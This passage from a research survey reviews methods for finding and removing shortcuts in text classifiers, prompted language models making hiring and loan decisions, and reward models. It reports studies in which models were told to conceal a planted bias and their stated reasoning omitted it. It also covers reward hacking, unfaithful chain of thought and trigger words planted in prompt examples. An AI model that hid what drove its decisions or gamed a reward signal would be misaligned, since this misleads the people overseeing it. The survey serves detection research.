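A more basic control is missing. Only about 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic, and any set with equal groups also has equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. That alone might explain much of the improvement. In LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, the researchers retrained the last layer on data balanced only by label. They used a version of the dataset that merges all the identities, which leaves four groups:

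| Group | Share of training data | Share after balancing the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 55.1% | 31% |
| Non-toxic, identity | 33.6% | 19% |
| Toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 21% |
| Toxic, identity | 6.6% | 29% |

The last column follows from the one before it. Balancing the labels nearly balances the groups, even though it uses no information about identity. Worst-group accuracy was 80.4% with balanced labels and 81.8% with balanced groups. Neither figure is comparable with the 16-group results. On MultiNLI, where the labels were already balanced, label balancing scored only 64.7%, compared with 70.8% for balanced groups.

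Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later confirmed that group balance is the main cause. They varied the group proportions in both stages of training and found that retraining brought a significant gain only when the data for the second stage was better balanced than the data for the first.

This would explain why the ten high-PMI words helped at all. All ten were insults and none named an identity, but sorting comments by insult and label still produces a set with balanced labels. The fairest estimate of what UNMASK's proposals add is therefore their lead of 3.65 points over the filtered words, rather than their lead of 12.87 points over ordinary training. Methods that name no pattern also come fairly close. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu et al., 2023) reports 68.7% for AFR, the loss-based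 method mentioned earlier, and 69.3% for Just Train Twice, though both used group-labelled validation data for tuning.

### A reversal that depends on which errors count

The ranking on CivilComments reversed when a product of experts was used instead of last-layer retraining. UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.96%, and the simple high-PMI words gave 69.34%.

The results for the 16 groups show why. Compared with the average of the three cheaper sources, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. A classifier that gives less weight to words such as "Muslim" wrongly flags fewer comments from people discussing their religion, but it also misses more abuse aimed at them.

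Average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.64% with UNMASK, 78.07% with the high-PMI words and 77.67% with ordinary training. The remedies mostly moved errors from one group to another. The insult words did better on worst-group accuracy because the hardest group for ordinary BERT was toxic comments about Christians. Whether they are the better choice depends on whether a site's operators worry more about silencing people or about leaving abuse online.

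### What the language model already knew

UNMASK found the overlap, negation and length shortcuts in MultiNLI without being given a list, but this may not be the independent rediscovery that Ravuru and Srivastava present it as. Researchers have published papers on these shortcuts since 2018, and GPT-4o was very probably trained on some of them. It may have reproduced the patterns from those papers instead of finding them in the examples. Withholding the labels doesn't prevent this, since a model that recognises MultiNLI can reproduce its known shortcuts without seeing the labels.

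The prompt also gives hints. It lists text length and comparisons between the two sentences as kinds of pattern to consider, and word overlap and length ratios as conditions a program can compute.

None of the appendices tests for prior knowledge of the shortcuts. The closest experiment replaces GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, which proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten final patterns and found all three families of shortcut. This shows that the search doesn't depend on one commercial product, but gpt-oss-120b was probably trained on the same papers. A better test would plant new shortcuts in a dataset, or use a dataset that nobody had yet analysed when the language model was trained. Planted shortcuts would also show how many the search misses. It missed mentions of men and women in CivilComments, although a list of words could easily have captured them. It also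 misses patterns of topic and style that its rules can't express.

The classifiers in these experiments, BERT and RoBERTa, are small models from 2018 and 2019. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, offer some evidence about newer models. They had two language models write NLI pairs from recent Wikipedia text, some in MultiNLI's style and others with instructions to avoid its known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. They kept 368 pairs, including some taken from revised articles, and all were too new for any of the eight large models they tested to have seen.

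When they deleted every noun, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs, but only 37% to 57% on the pairs without cues. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of that performance on the pairs without cues. Large models can evidently use the same cues as BERT. But they were still right on 93% to 98% of intact pairs without cues, so these results don't show how often a cue decides the answer when the whole text is available. Edits like UNMASK's could measure how often that happens.

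## Hiring, loans and admissions: testing a prompted model from outside

A bank can use a language model to assess loan applications without training one, by writing instructions, pasting an application below them and reading the answer. This leaves the bank without labelled examples in which to count patterns, and if it reaches the model only over the internet, it can't inspect the model's features or retrain its last layer. It can still edit an application and see whether the answer changes. UNMASK tests classifiers in a similar way, but it first selects patterns by their odds ratios, which require labels.

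A prompt may also include a few solved examples. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model works out a task from such examples without any change to its parameters. Song and colleagues divide the shortcuts of prompted models into two kinds. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences that a model has whatever examples the prompt contains, such as favouring the first answer option. As another example, if a text says only that Bill Gates went to a Microsoft building, a model asked about that visit may answer that he founded Microsoft. These preferences probably come from pre-training text and later training on instructions. Acquired shortcuts come from the examples in the prompt. If every example that mentions a city is labelled negative, the model may label the next sentence about a city negative too.

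Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* how easily models acquire such shortcuts. They gave models four labelled reviews, added a meaningless trigger to those with one of the labels, and then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, normally labelled 96.0% of film-review sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell by 20.6 percentage points when the trigger was a common word and by 33.7 points when it was the sentence "This is a shortcut." Adding triggers only to the prompt, or only to the test reviews, changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so the drop came from the link between trigger and label. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in just one of them was enough to lower accuracy.

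Tang and colleagues also report that larger models are more vulnerable. The common word lowered GPT2-large's accuracy by 33.7 points on average and GPT2-base's by only 1.0, but GPT2-base was already close to guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further. The OPT models are better evidence. On the same film reviews, the three smaller ones lost between 0.8 and 8.5 points.

### Six shortcuts fixed in advance

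Most tests of prompted models start from known shortcuts. Shortcut Suite, which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, introduced, covers six types, mainly in natural language inference. Three come from HANS, and the other three are modified MultiNLI pairs. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Test set | Instructions only | With three examples | Told to reason step by step |
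|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 85.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Hypothesis reuses the premise's words, not entailed | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, not entailed | 73.5% | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| Hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise, not entailed | 80.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| "And green is not red" or similar added to the hypothesis | 54.3% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
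| "And red is red" or similar added five times | 67.4% | 69.7% | 75.2% |
| Premise rewritten in biblical English | 70.0% | 72.0% | 69.3% |

GPT-4 had no trouble with plain word overlap, but the added negation lowered its accuracy by 31 points. It answered "contradiction" more often on those pairs, as expected if it relied on negation words. Some of the other errors may have a different cause. A premise about temples doesn't include the fact that green is not red, so a reader who interprets entailment informally might answer "neutral". Rewriting a premise in biblical English can also change its meaning or make it harder to follow.

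Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but with it GPT-4's accuracy rose on three of the six modified sets, stayed the same on one and fell on two. Adding solved examples to the prompt sometimes greatly reduced other models' accuracy. With three examples, LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with shared words fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, because it answered "entailment" almost every time.

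A suite like this can compare models only on shortcuts that researchers already know. A bank couldn't use it to find out whether a model favors loan applications written in a formal tone, because the suite has no test for tone.

### Proposing concepts from thirty applications

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a method that searches for biases without a list of features to check, labels or access to the model's weights. They call any feature that systematically shifts the model's decisions a bias, without implying that the shift is unfair. They tested the method on three yes-or-no decisions. In the hiring task, the model decides whether to interview a candidate for a software engineering job, using 1,336 résumés. The other two tasks use 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

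The search first converts each application into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the applications into ten clusters. It gives three from each cluster, 30 in total, to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which proposes concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, o3 writes one instruction for making it more prominent and another for making it less prominent. The search does not give o3 the tested model's answers. The concepts can be anything a language model can edit, including tone, whereas UNMASK's patterns had to be rules that a program can check.

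A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the instructions and writes two versions of each application. A third, GPT-5.2, reads up to 100 of these pairs per concept and rates how well each pair isolates the concept. Arcuschin and colleagues drop the concept unless at least 75% of the pairs get one of the top two ratings. This check removed 42% of the concepts. It removed résumé length because the shortened résumés had also lost achievements, and one version of age because the edits that made candidates seem older also gave them more experience. Across the three tasks, 321 of 647 proposals remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

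The prompt asks o3 which features "a malicious or biased human" might use and tells it to look for protected attributes, so it would be surprising if o3 had not proposed gender and race. The evidence that these attributes affect decisions comes from the edits, so the prompt's wording doesn't weaken it.

### Counting the decisions that flip

The tested model then decides on both versions of each application. These invented counts come from 1,000 loan applications, each written once with a woman's name and once with a man's:

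| | Man's version approved | Man's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's version approved** | 620 | 80 |
| **Woman's version rejected** | 40 | 260 |

The model approves 70% of the women's versions and 66% of the men's, an effect of 4 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 880 pairs with the same decision and looks only at the 120 that flipped. If gender made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other,

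$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{80-40}{\sqrt{120}}=3.65,$$

and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.026% of the time. The models answer with some randomness, so a few decisions would flip even between two identical applications, but those flips would tend to cancel out.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the 1,000 women's applications and 1,000 men's applications had come from different people, the same approval rates would give a $z$ of 1.92, which isn't significant even at the usual 5% level.

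Because the search tests many concepts, Arcuschin and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of concepts, as Gardner and colleagues did for words. With 80 concepts, the limit is 0.05/80 = 0.0625%, and the invented gender effect still passes.

To save money, the search starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages. It stops early for a concept whose effect is already beyond doubt. The bar for this is very high at first, because checking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result. If $z_{\text{final}}$ is the value needed with all the data, the value needed after a fraction $t$ of the data is

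$$z_t=\frac{z_{\text{final}}}{\sqrt t}.$$

With 80 concepts, $z_{\text{final}}$ is 3.42, so the required value is 4.84 halfway through and about 8.8 after the first 200 of the 1,336 résumés. The search also drops a concept if its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1%. These two rules cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for all three tasks and seven models.

### What moved the decisions

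The seven models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The search reported 52 effects, of between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points. These are some of them:

| Version the model favoured | Task | Model | Effect in points | Reasoning cites it when the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated minority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
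| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female name and pronouns | Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Ability in Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| English without errors | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

In one loan application, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the applicant was Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the loan. When the applicant was African American, it called the same income strong and approved the loan. Either response might be reasonable on its own, and a single pair could differ by chance, but the test found a consistent difference across 1,490 pairs of applications.

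Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Gender effects appeared in five of the seven models in hiring, five in loans and three in admissions. Working by hand, Karvonen and Marks had already found gender and race effects of 6 to 12 points in the same résumés. The hiring effects are smaller here, perhaps because the models reasoned before answering. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but say they have no direct evidence.

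The 52 effects include many near-duplicates. For example, six of the hiring concepts are different ways of indicating gender. The effect sizes are also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because the strict threshold excludes borderline effects, but effects that pass a strict threshold tend to be overestimated, since an overestimate is more likely to pass. The 95% intervals include zero for 17 of the 52 effects, but these intervals are wider than necessary because they treat the two versions as separate samples.

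Repeating the search gives broadly similar results. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender effect every time, effects of formal tone and correct English four times, and a preference for minority ethnicity only twice, so one run can easily miss a real effect.

### Did the edits change only one thing?

The evidence for gender is fairly easy to interpret, because most of the edits change only names and pronouns. The new findings are less certain. In the published example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation, just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a "much-needed vacation" with family. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual applicant and approved the formal one, but the edit had changed the reason for the holiday as well as the tone.

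The Spanish edits add a skill to the résumé, and sometimes experience as a translator. To see whether any language would have the same effect, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on four models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points. The change ranged from −2.5 to +2.0 points for French and German, and from 0 to +5.5 for Mandarin. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Spanish suggests an ethnic or cultural background as well as a skill. But no language had a significant effect after correction, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only model for which they had reported the Spanish effect in the main search.

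Another of their experiments makes the Spanish result harder to interpret. They rewrote the edits for nine hiring concepts three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. Adding Spanish to a résumé raised the interview rate by 1.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 for skill in operating equipment and 2.8 for willingness to relocate. The search had not reported either of the last two as a bias. For this model at least, adding Spanish helped no more than other small additions.

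### Stated reasoning as evidence

The last column of the earlier table comes from the search's other filter. Each model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. GPT-5-mini judges whether this reasoning uses the concept to justify the decision. If it does in more than 30% of the model's ordinary responses, the search drops the concept without testing it. The search applies the same limit to pairs where the decision flipped. Someone who only read the reasoning would probably miss the influences that remain.

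GPT-5-mini agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 84 of 100 responses. Most of its errors come from mistaking a mention for a justification. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentions an applicant's background and then calls it irrelevant to the loan, which GPT-5-mini may count as citing it. Grok's admissions decisions may not have been neutral even though no effects were reported, because its reasoning cited 87% of the candidate concepts too often for the search to test them. One of these was race, which Grok cited in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1.

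A mention of a feature in the model's reasoning is therefore useful evidence that the feature matters, though it still needs checking, while the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to agree or disagree with political statements while answering as a "Radical Republican". This raised its rate of agreement by 32.3 points, and its reasoning mentioned the role 48% of the time. When they also told it to hide the role, the mentions stopped, but the effect remained, at 38.7 points.

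A model's written reasoning can look normal even when it leaves out what really influenced the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies models that use a hint in the prompt to reach an answer while writing a plausible step-by-step solution. Here too, the evidence comes from changing the input, since the paper counts a solution as shortcut reasoning if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it.

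Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make its reasoning more complete. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledge artificial cues, such as a professor's supposed answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base, but on loans the filter removed nearly the same share of significant concepts for both: 97.0% for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for the ordinary model, leaving three for each. An applicant's gender or tone may be harder for a model to report than an explicit hint.

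### Planted biases

To find out how much the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its prompt. They took 20 concepts from the loan task and told the model to favour one side or the other. In half of the 80 trials they told it to conceal the preference, and in the other half to state it openly. The search detected 34 of the 40 concealed biases (85%), always in the right direction, and filtered out all 40 open ones. In the six it missed, the decisions shifted significantly, but GPT-5-mini judged that the reasoning had cited the concept.

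This was an easy test in two respects. The prompts told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, which should produce a far larger effect than the 2 to 6 points seen for most natural biases. The 20 concepts also came from the search's own list, so the trials don't show whether o3 would have proposed a bias chosen by someone else.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers some evidence on that question. A language model read descriptions of odd behaviours whose causes researchers had already found, and guessed the causes. For each behaviour, its first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. However, this model was given the behaviour to explain, while o3 in the search sees only applications and has to guess what might matter.

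### When is an influence a shortcut?

The search shows only that a feature changes a model's decisions. It can't show that the feature predicts the correct decision, because nobody has labelled these applications with one. Whether the feature is a shortcut depends on its relevance to the task, which Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to judge. In one of their tests, on Gemma-2-9B, the only concept the search reported was a lower ratio of loan to income. Any lender would consider that relevant, whether or not the model's reasoning mentions it.

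The filter on stated reasoning causes the opposite problem, because a shortcut is no less harmful when a model cites it openly. In hiring, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20.0 points, and correct English raised it by 21.5 points. The search discarded both factors because the models mentioned them in their reasoning, although their effects were several times larger than any it reported. An employer might consider either factor legitimate, but would want to know about both.

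Such cases were common. In the six models other than Grok, 83% of the concepts that the search did not report had failed the check on reasoning, and more than half of those failed it before their effect was tested. Someone looking for all of a model's shortcuts, not only the unstated ones, should leave this check out. The paired edits work without it, though testing every concept would take more model calls.

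### Averaging over the edits

Arcuschin and colleagues did not test any way of removing the effects they found. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, offer a method that works on a model nobody can retrain. For each text $x$, a second model writes one version for every value $s$ of the shortcut, such as "man" and "woman". The final score is a weighted average of the tested model's probabilities:

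$$f(x)=\sum_s w_s\,\mathcal{M}\big(x_s\big),$$

where $x_s$ is the version with value $s$ and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model's probability for the label. If the edits are perfect and the weights are fixed, it makes no difference whether the original text described a man or a woman.

Matton and colleagues prove that averaging predictions with fixed weights also ranks texts correctly, provided the shortcut and the genuine evidence are independent once the label is known. Each value of the shortcut then adds a constant $\lambda(s)$ to the model's log-odds. Suppose 95% of one class and 5% of the other share a value, so $\lambda$ is $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ for that value and −2.94 for the other. A biography whose genuine evidence supports a probability of 0.70 gets 0.98 with one value and 0.11 with the other, averaging 0.54. A biography whose evidence supports 0.40 gets 0.93 and 0.03, averaging 0.48.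 The first still ranks higher, but both averages are too close to one half to use as probabilities.

They tested six open models on telling attorneys from paralegals and on grading solutions to mathematics problems. For the second task, they added a user's opinion of whether the solution was correct. The test data reversed the usual pattern, so that relying on gender or on the user's opinion led to mistakes. These AUC scores are averages over the models:

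| | Attorney or paralegal | Grading mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.762 | 0.113 |
| Prompted only, averaged over edits | 0.792 | 0.609 |
| Fine-tuned on data with the shortcut | 0.378 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuned, averaged over edits | 0.945 | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.945 | 0.791 |

On the mathematics task, the prompted models had an AUC of 0.113, meaning they ranked solutions almost backwards, because they followed the user's misleading opinion. Averaging removed most of this effect, but the models remained poor at judging the solutions. For the prompted models on the occupations task, where gender mattered less to begin with, the gain was only 0.03.

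The method requires someone to name the shortcut and list its values, and Matton and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that discover shortcuts. A lender could first search for shortcuts and then average over the features it judged irrelevant. This would be simple for gender, which can be changed by editing names and pronouns. For formal tone, a language model would have to rewrite every application, and the published example shows that a rewrite can easily change the content too.

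### Other searches of prompted models

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the tested model labels a set of texts. It is then given small batches with equal numbers of texts from each predicted label, and proposes concepts that separate the labels. Unlike o3 in the hiring search, it is shown the decisions it has to explain. It then rewrites the texts many times, changing one concept at a time, and an algorithm uses the results to draw a graph of which concepts affect each other and the answer. Three models produced similar concepts for synthetic patient descriptions but different ones for film reviews.

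The procedure explains a model's decisions in general and doesn't separate shortcuts from legitimate evidence. It would also miss rare shortcuts. With two labels, it keeps a concept only if the model treats it as evidence for just one of them in more than half of the texts, so it would drop a shortcut based on Spielberg's name, which few film reviews mention. The same model proposes the concepts, judges whether they are present and writes the edits, so any blind spot it has affects every stage.

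*Spurious Prompts* (2026) searches system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, instead of the texts. It finds prompts that have nothing to do with the task but still change the answers. For example, some make a model repeatedly choose the first option.

Little research has looked for shortcuts that a model acquires from the examples in its prompt. Tang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that interpretation methods might detect them, but the more recent searches described here look at the texts to be judged or at the instructions. Researchers count patterns in large datasets, but a prompt has too few examples for this to work. If a prompt has four examples, two for each label, and a feature has an even chance of appearing in each, the feature will match the labels perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Out of 100 such features, about 12 would look like perfect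 predictors by chance. A developer would learn more by editing a feature out of the examples and checking whether the model's answers to new texts change.

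## Reward models: several shortcuts in one task

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one, and then use its scores in place of people's judgements. They may use the scores to pick the best of many answers or to train the chatbot further. A chatbot trained this way tends to pick up the reward model's shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. If long answers score well, for example, the chatbot learns to pad its answers.

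The usual training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x).$$

Here $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Training therefore teaches the model to give higher scores to whatever preferred answers have more of.

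The two answers in a pair usually differ in many ways, but the person's choice records only which one they preferred. A careful answer tends to be longer, more clearly formatted and more confident in tone than a careless one, and to agree with the user when the user is right. All four features can predict the choice, and each can separately raise the reward model's score. In an invented example, a correct but plain answer earns 2.0 for accuracy, while a wrong one earns 0.8 for length, 0.5 for formatting, 0.5 for agreeing with the user and 0.4 for confident tone. The wrong answer wins by 2.2 to 2.0, although no single shortcut would have been enough.

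*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives a real example with two answers to a question about autumn leaves. One is long, uses bold text, opens with "Sure!" and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. The reward model FsfairX gave the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. The scores are almost tied, but a system that keeps only the higher-scoring answer would keep the wrong one.

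### Searching the preference pairs

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search stage of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preference comparisons with six subsets. Each example consisted of a prompt and its chosen and rejected answers. As before, each pattern had to be a rule that a short program could check.

The results differed by subset. In the one called Focus, nine of the top ten patterns concerned length and formatting rather than particular words, and they marked the rejected answers. Length also mattered in Ties (odds ratio 2.0), Markdown headers in Factuality, and a teacherly opening in Math. The strongest pattern was in Safety, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, meaning that every match had the same outcome. (With no exceptions at all the odds ratio would be infinite, so the finite figure presumably reflects rounding or an adjustment for an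 empty cell.)

That last pattern may not be a shortcut, because refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, and refusals commonly begin with an apology. An edit that kept the refusal but removed the apology would show whether the apology itself affects a reward model's score. Ravuru and Srivastava made no such edits here, because they ran the search without a reward model to test. RewardBench2 is also a test set, so its patterns show how a reward model could score well on the benchmark, not what any reward model learned from its training data.

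In the Precise_IF subset, none of 95 candidates survived. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this could mean either that the subset has no surface patterns or that it has some their programs can't express. If its prompts require particular formats, as the name suggests, the right format would change from prompt to prompt and no fixed pattern would predict the winner.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can search for shortcuts without a program for each pattern. Peng and colleagues' method for headlines can be applied to preference data by training an SAE on the answers, subtracting one answer's features from the other's, and looking for differences that predict which answer people chose. Movva and colleagues have analysed preference data in a similar way. However, the features may not match individual attributes well. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a plain SAE on the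 differences between a reward model's internal representations of preferred and rejected answers. For each attribute on a list, such as length or confidence, they picked the feature that tracked it best. On new data, the average correlation between these features and their attributes was only 0.26. It rose to 0.55 when they used measurements and rewrites to train chosen features to represent specific attributes, but this requires naming the attributes first.

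*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to search for unreliable features by editing the answers, for example by adding a warning to the better answer and a sentence of praise to the worse one. In one case, about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the reward model first preferred the correct answer, August 2, but switched to July 4 after these edits. SAE features separated the edited pairs from the ordinary ones much better than raw activations did, and suppressing the features that had become unusually active reduced the errors. The search finds only features that respond to the chosen edits. Adding a warning may also change which answer should be preferred, since a person might hesitate over an answer that carries a warning about itself.

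### Asking what moves a particular reward model

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and describe behaviours that might account for the difference in the scores a reward model gives them. To test each proposed behaviour, a language model adds it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. The explainer is then trained further, with proposals that pass both tests as good examples and proposals that fail as bad ones.

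With this feedback, the share of an explainer's proposals for FsfairX that passed both tests on new pairs rose from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, so plausible descriptions need checking even when they come from a model trained to write them.

He et al. used 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to derive six behaviours that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer. They illustrate each with a change to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

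| Behaviour | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in other words |
| Polished style | "May anticipate" replaces "can expect" |
| Mirroring the prompt | Restates the user's earlier figure first |
| Broadening the scope | Mentions precision and recall |
| Assertiveness | "Should expect" replaces "can expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

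A search limited to "confidence" could easily have missed the last two edits, because one makes the answer firmer and the other adds a doubt. The last edit also changes the content, because it adds a figure of 80–90% that nothing in the prompt supports.

The search relied on some prior knowledge, even though it had no list of biases to check. He et al. trained the explainer partly on two datasets chosen to cover known kinds of reward hacking. They also used GPT-5.5 to group the behaviours and filter out those that seemed relevant to quality, so much of the judgement about which behaviours were shortcuts came from a language model.

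To repair a reward model, they took ordinary preference pairs, left the preferred answer alone and added one of the behaviours to the rejected answer. Training on these pairs teaches the model that the behaviour doesn't make an answer better. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of general preference data. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of superficial biases:

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | General data | Targeted data |
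|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, more general data alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain, so without the general-data column the repair would look much more effective than it was. Targeting added 2.5 to 5.3 points for the first two reward models and almost nothing for Skywork. He and colleagues did not compare their six behaviours with a standard list of biases, so the results support targeted rewriting but don't show how much the search contributed.

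### Biases that a linear edit can and cannot remove

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong, recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. Each test began with a suspected bias rather than an open search, but two of the suspicions were new for reward models. One was that the order of the answer options affects the score, and the other was that reward models favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models.

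Fein and colleagues measured length bias with school mathematics problems, where a solution can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a concise correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. The DeBERTa model scored padded solutions higher than concise ones. Several newer models did the opposite, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

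Their remedy is a form of concept erasure, applied to the reward model's final activations. The direction $\mathbf{p}$ is the difference between the average activations of, say, padded and concise answers, scaled to length 1. Each activation $\mathbf{h}$ then becomes

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the edit removes everything along $\mathbf{p}$. As an invented example, suppose a padded answer measures 3 along this direction, a concise one measures 1, and the reward model multiplies the measurement by 0.4. Before the edit, the padded answer gains 1.2 and the concise one 0.4. After it, neither gains anything, so the padded answer loses its advantage of 0.8. The edit also removes any genuine evidence that lies along the same direction.

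| Bias | Before the edit | Result of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding helps in the DeBERTa model and hurts in several newer ones | Smaller gaps |
| Hedged wording | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer is hedged | Less bias in all five models |
| Order of options | Deviations of 2% to 28% between positions | Less variation in three models |
| Agreement with the user | A user's wrong suggestion wins 24% to 63% of the time | No gain without other losses |
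| Another model's style | Correlations with the score average 0.08 to 0.12 in size | Judged too entangled with content |

The agreement figures cover only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. A linear edit could not reduce agreement with wrong users without doing some harm, such as reducing agreement with users who were right. In the model's activations, agreement with the user apparently overlaps with useful evidence about the answer.

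Even the simpler biases need different treatment in different models. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose between answers marked as low, medium or high confidence, and measured how well its choices correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in one built on Llama. The Llama-based model was already using the confidence labels fairly well, so the edit removed useful information. A half-strength edit left that model's correlation about the same.

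The length edit brought modest practical gains. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Fein and colleagues suggest that the more complex biases are hard to remove with a linear edit because spurious features correlate with one another as well as with quality. An edit aimed at one feature may then redirect the bias instead of removing it. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2023 study of images by Zhiheng Li and colleagues. They used UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in which both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts, and found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut could increase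 reliance on the other. They called this the Whac-A-Mole effect.

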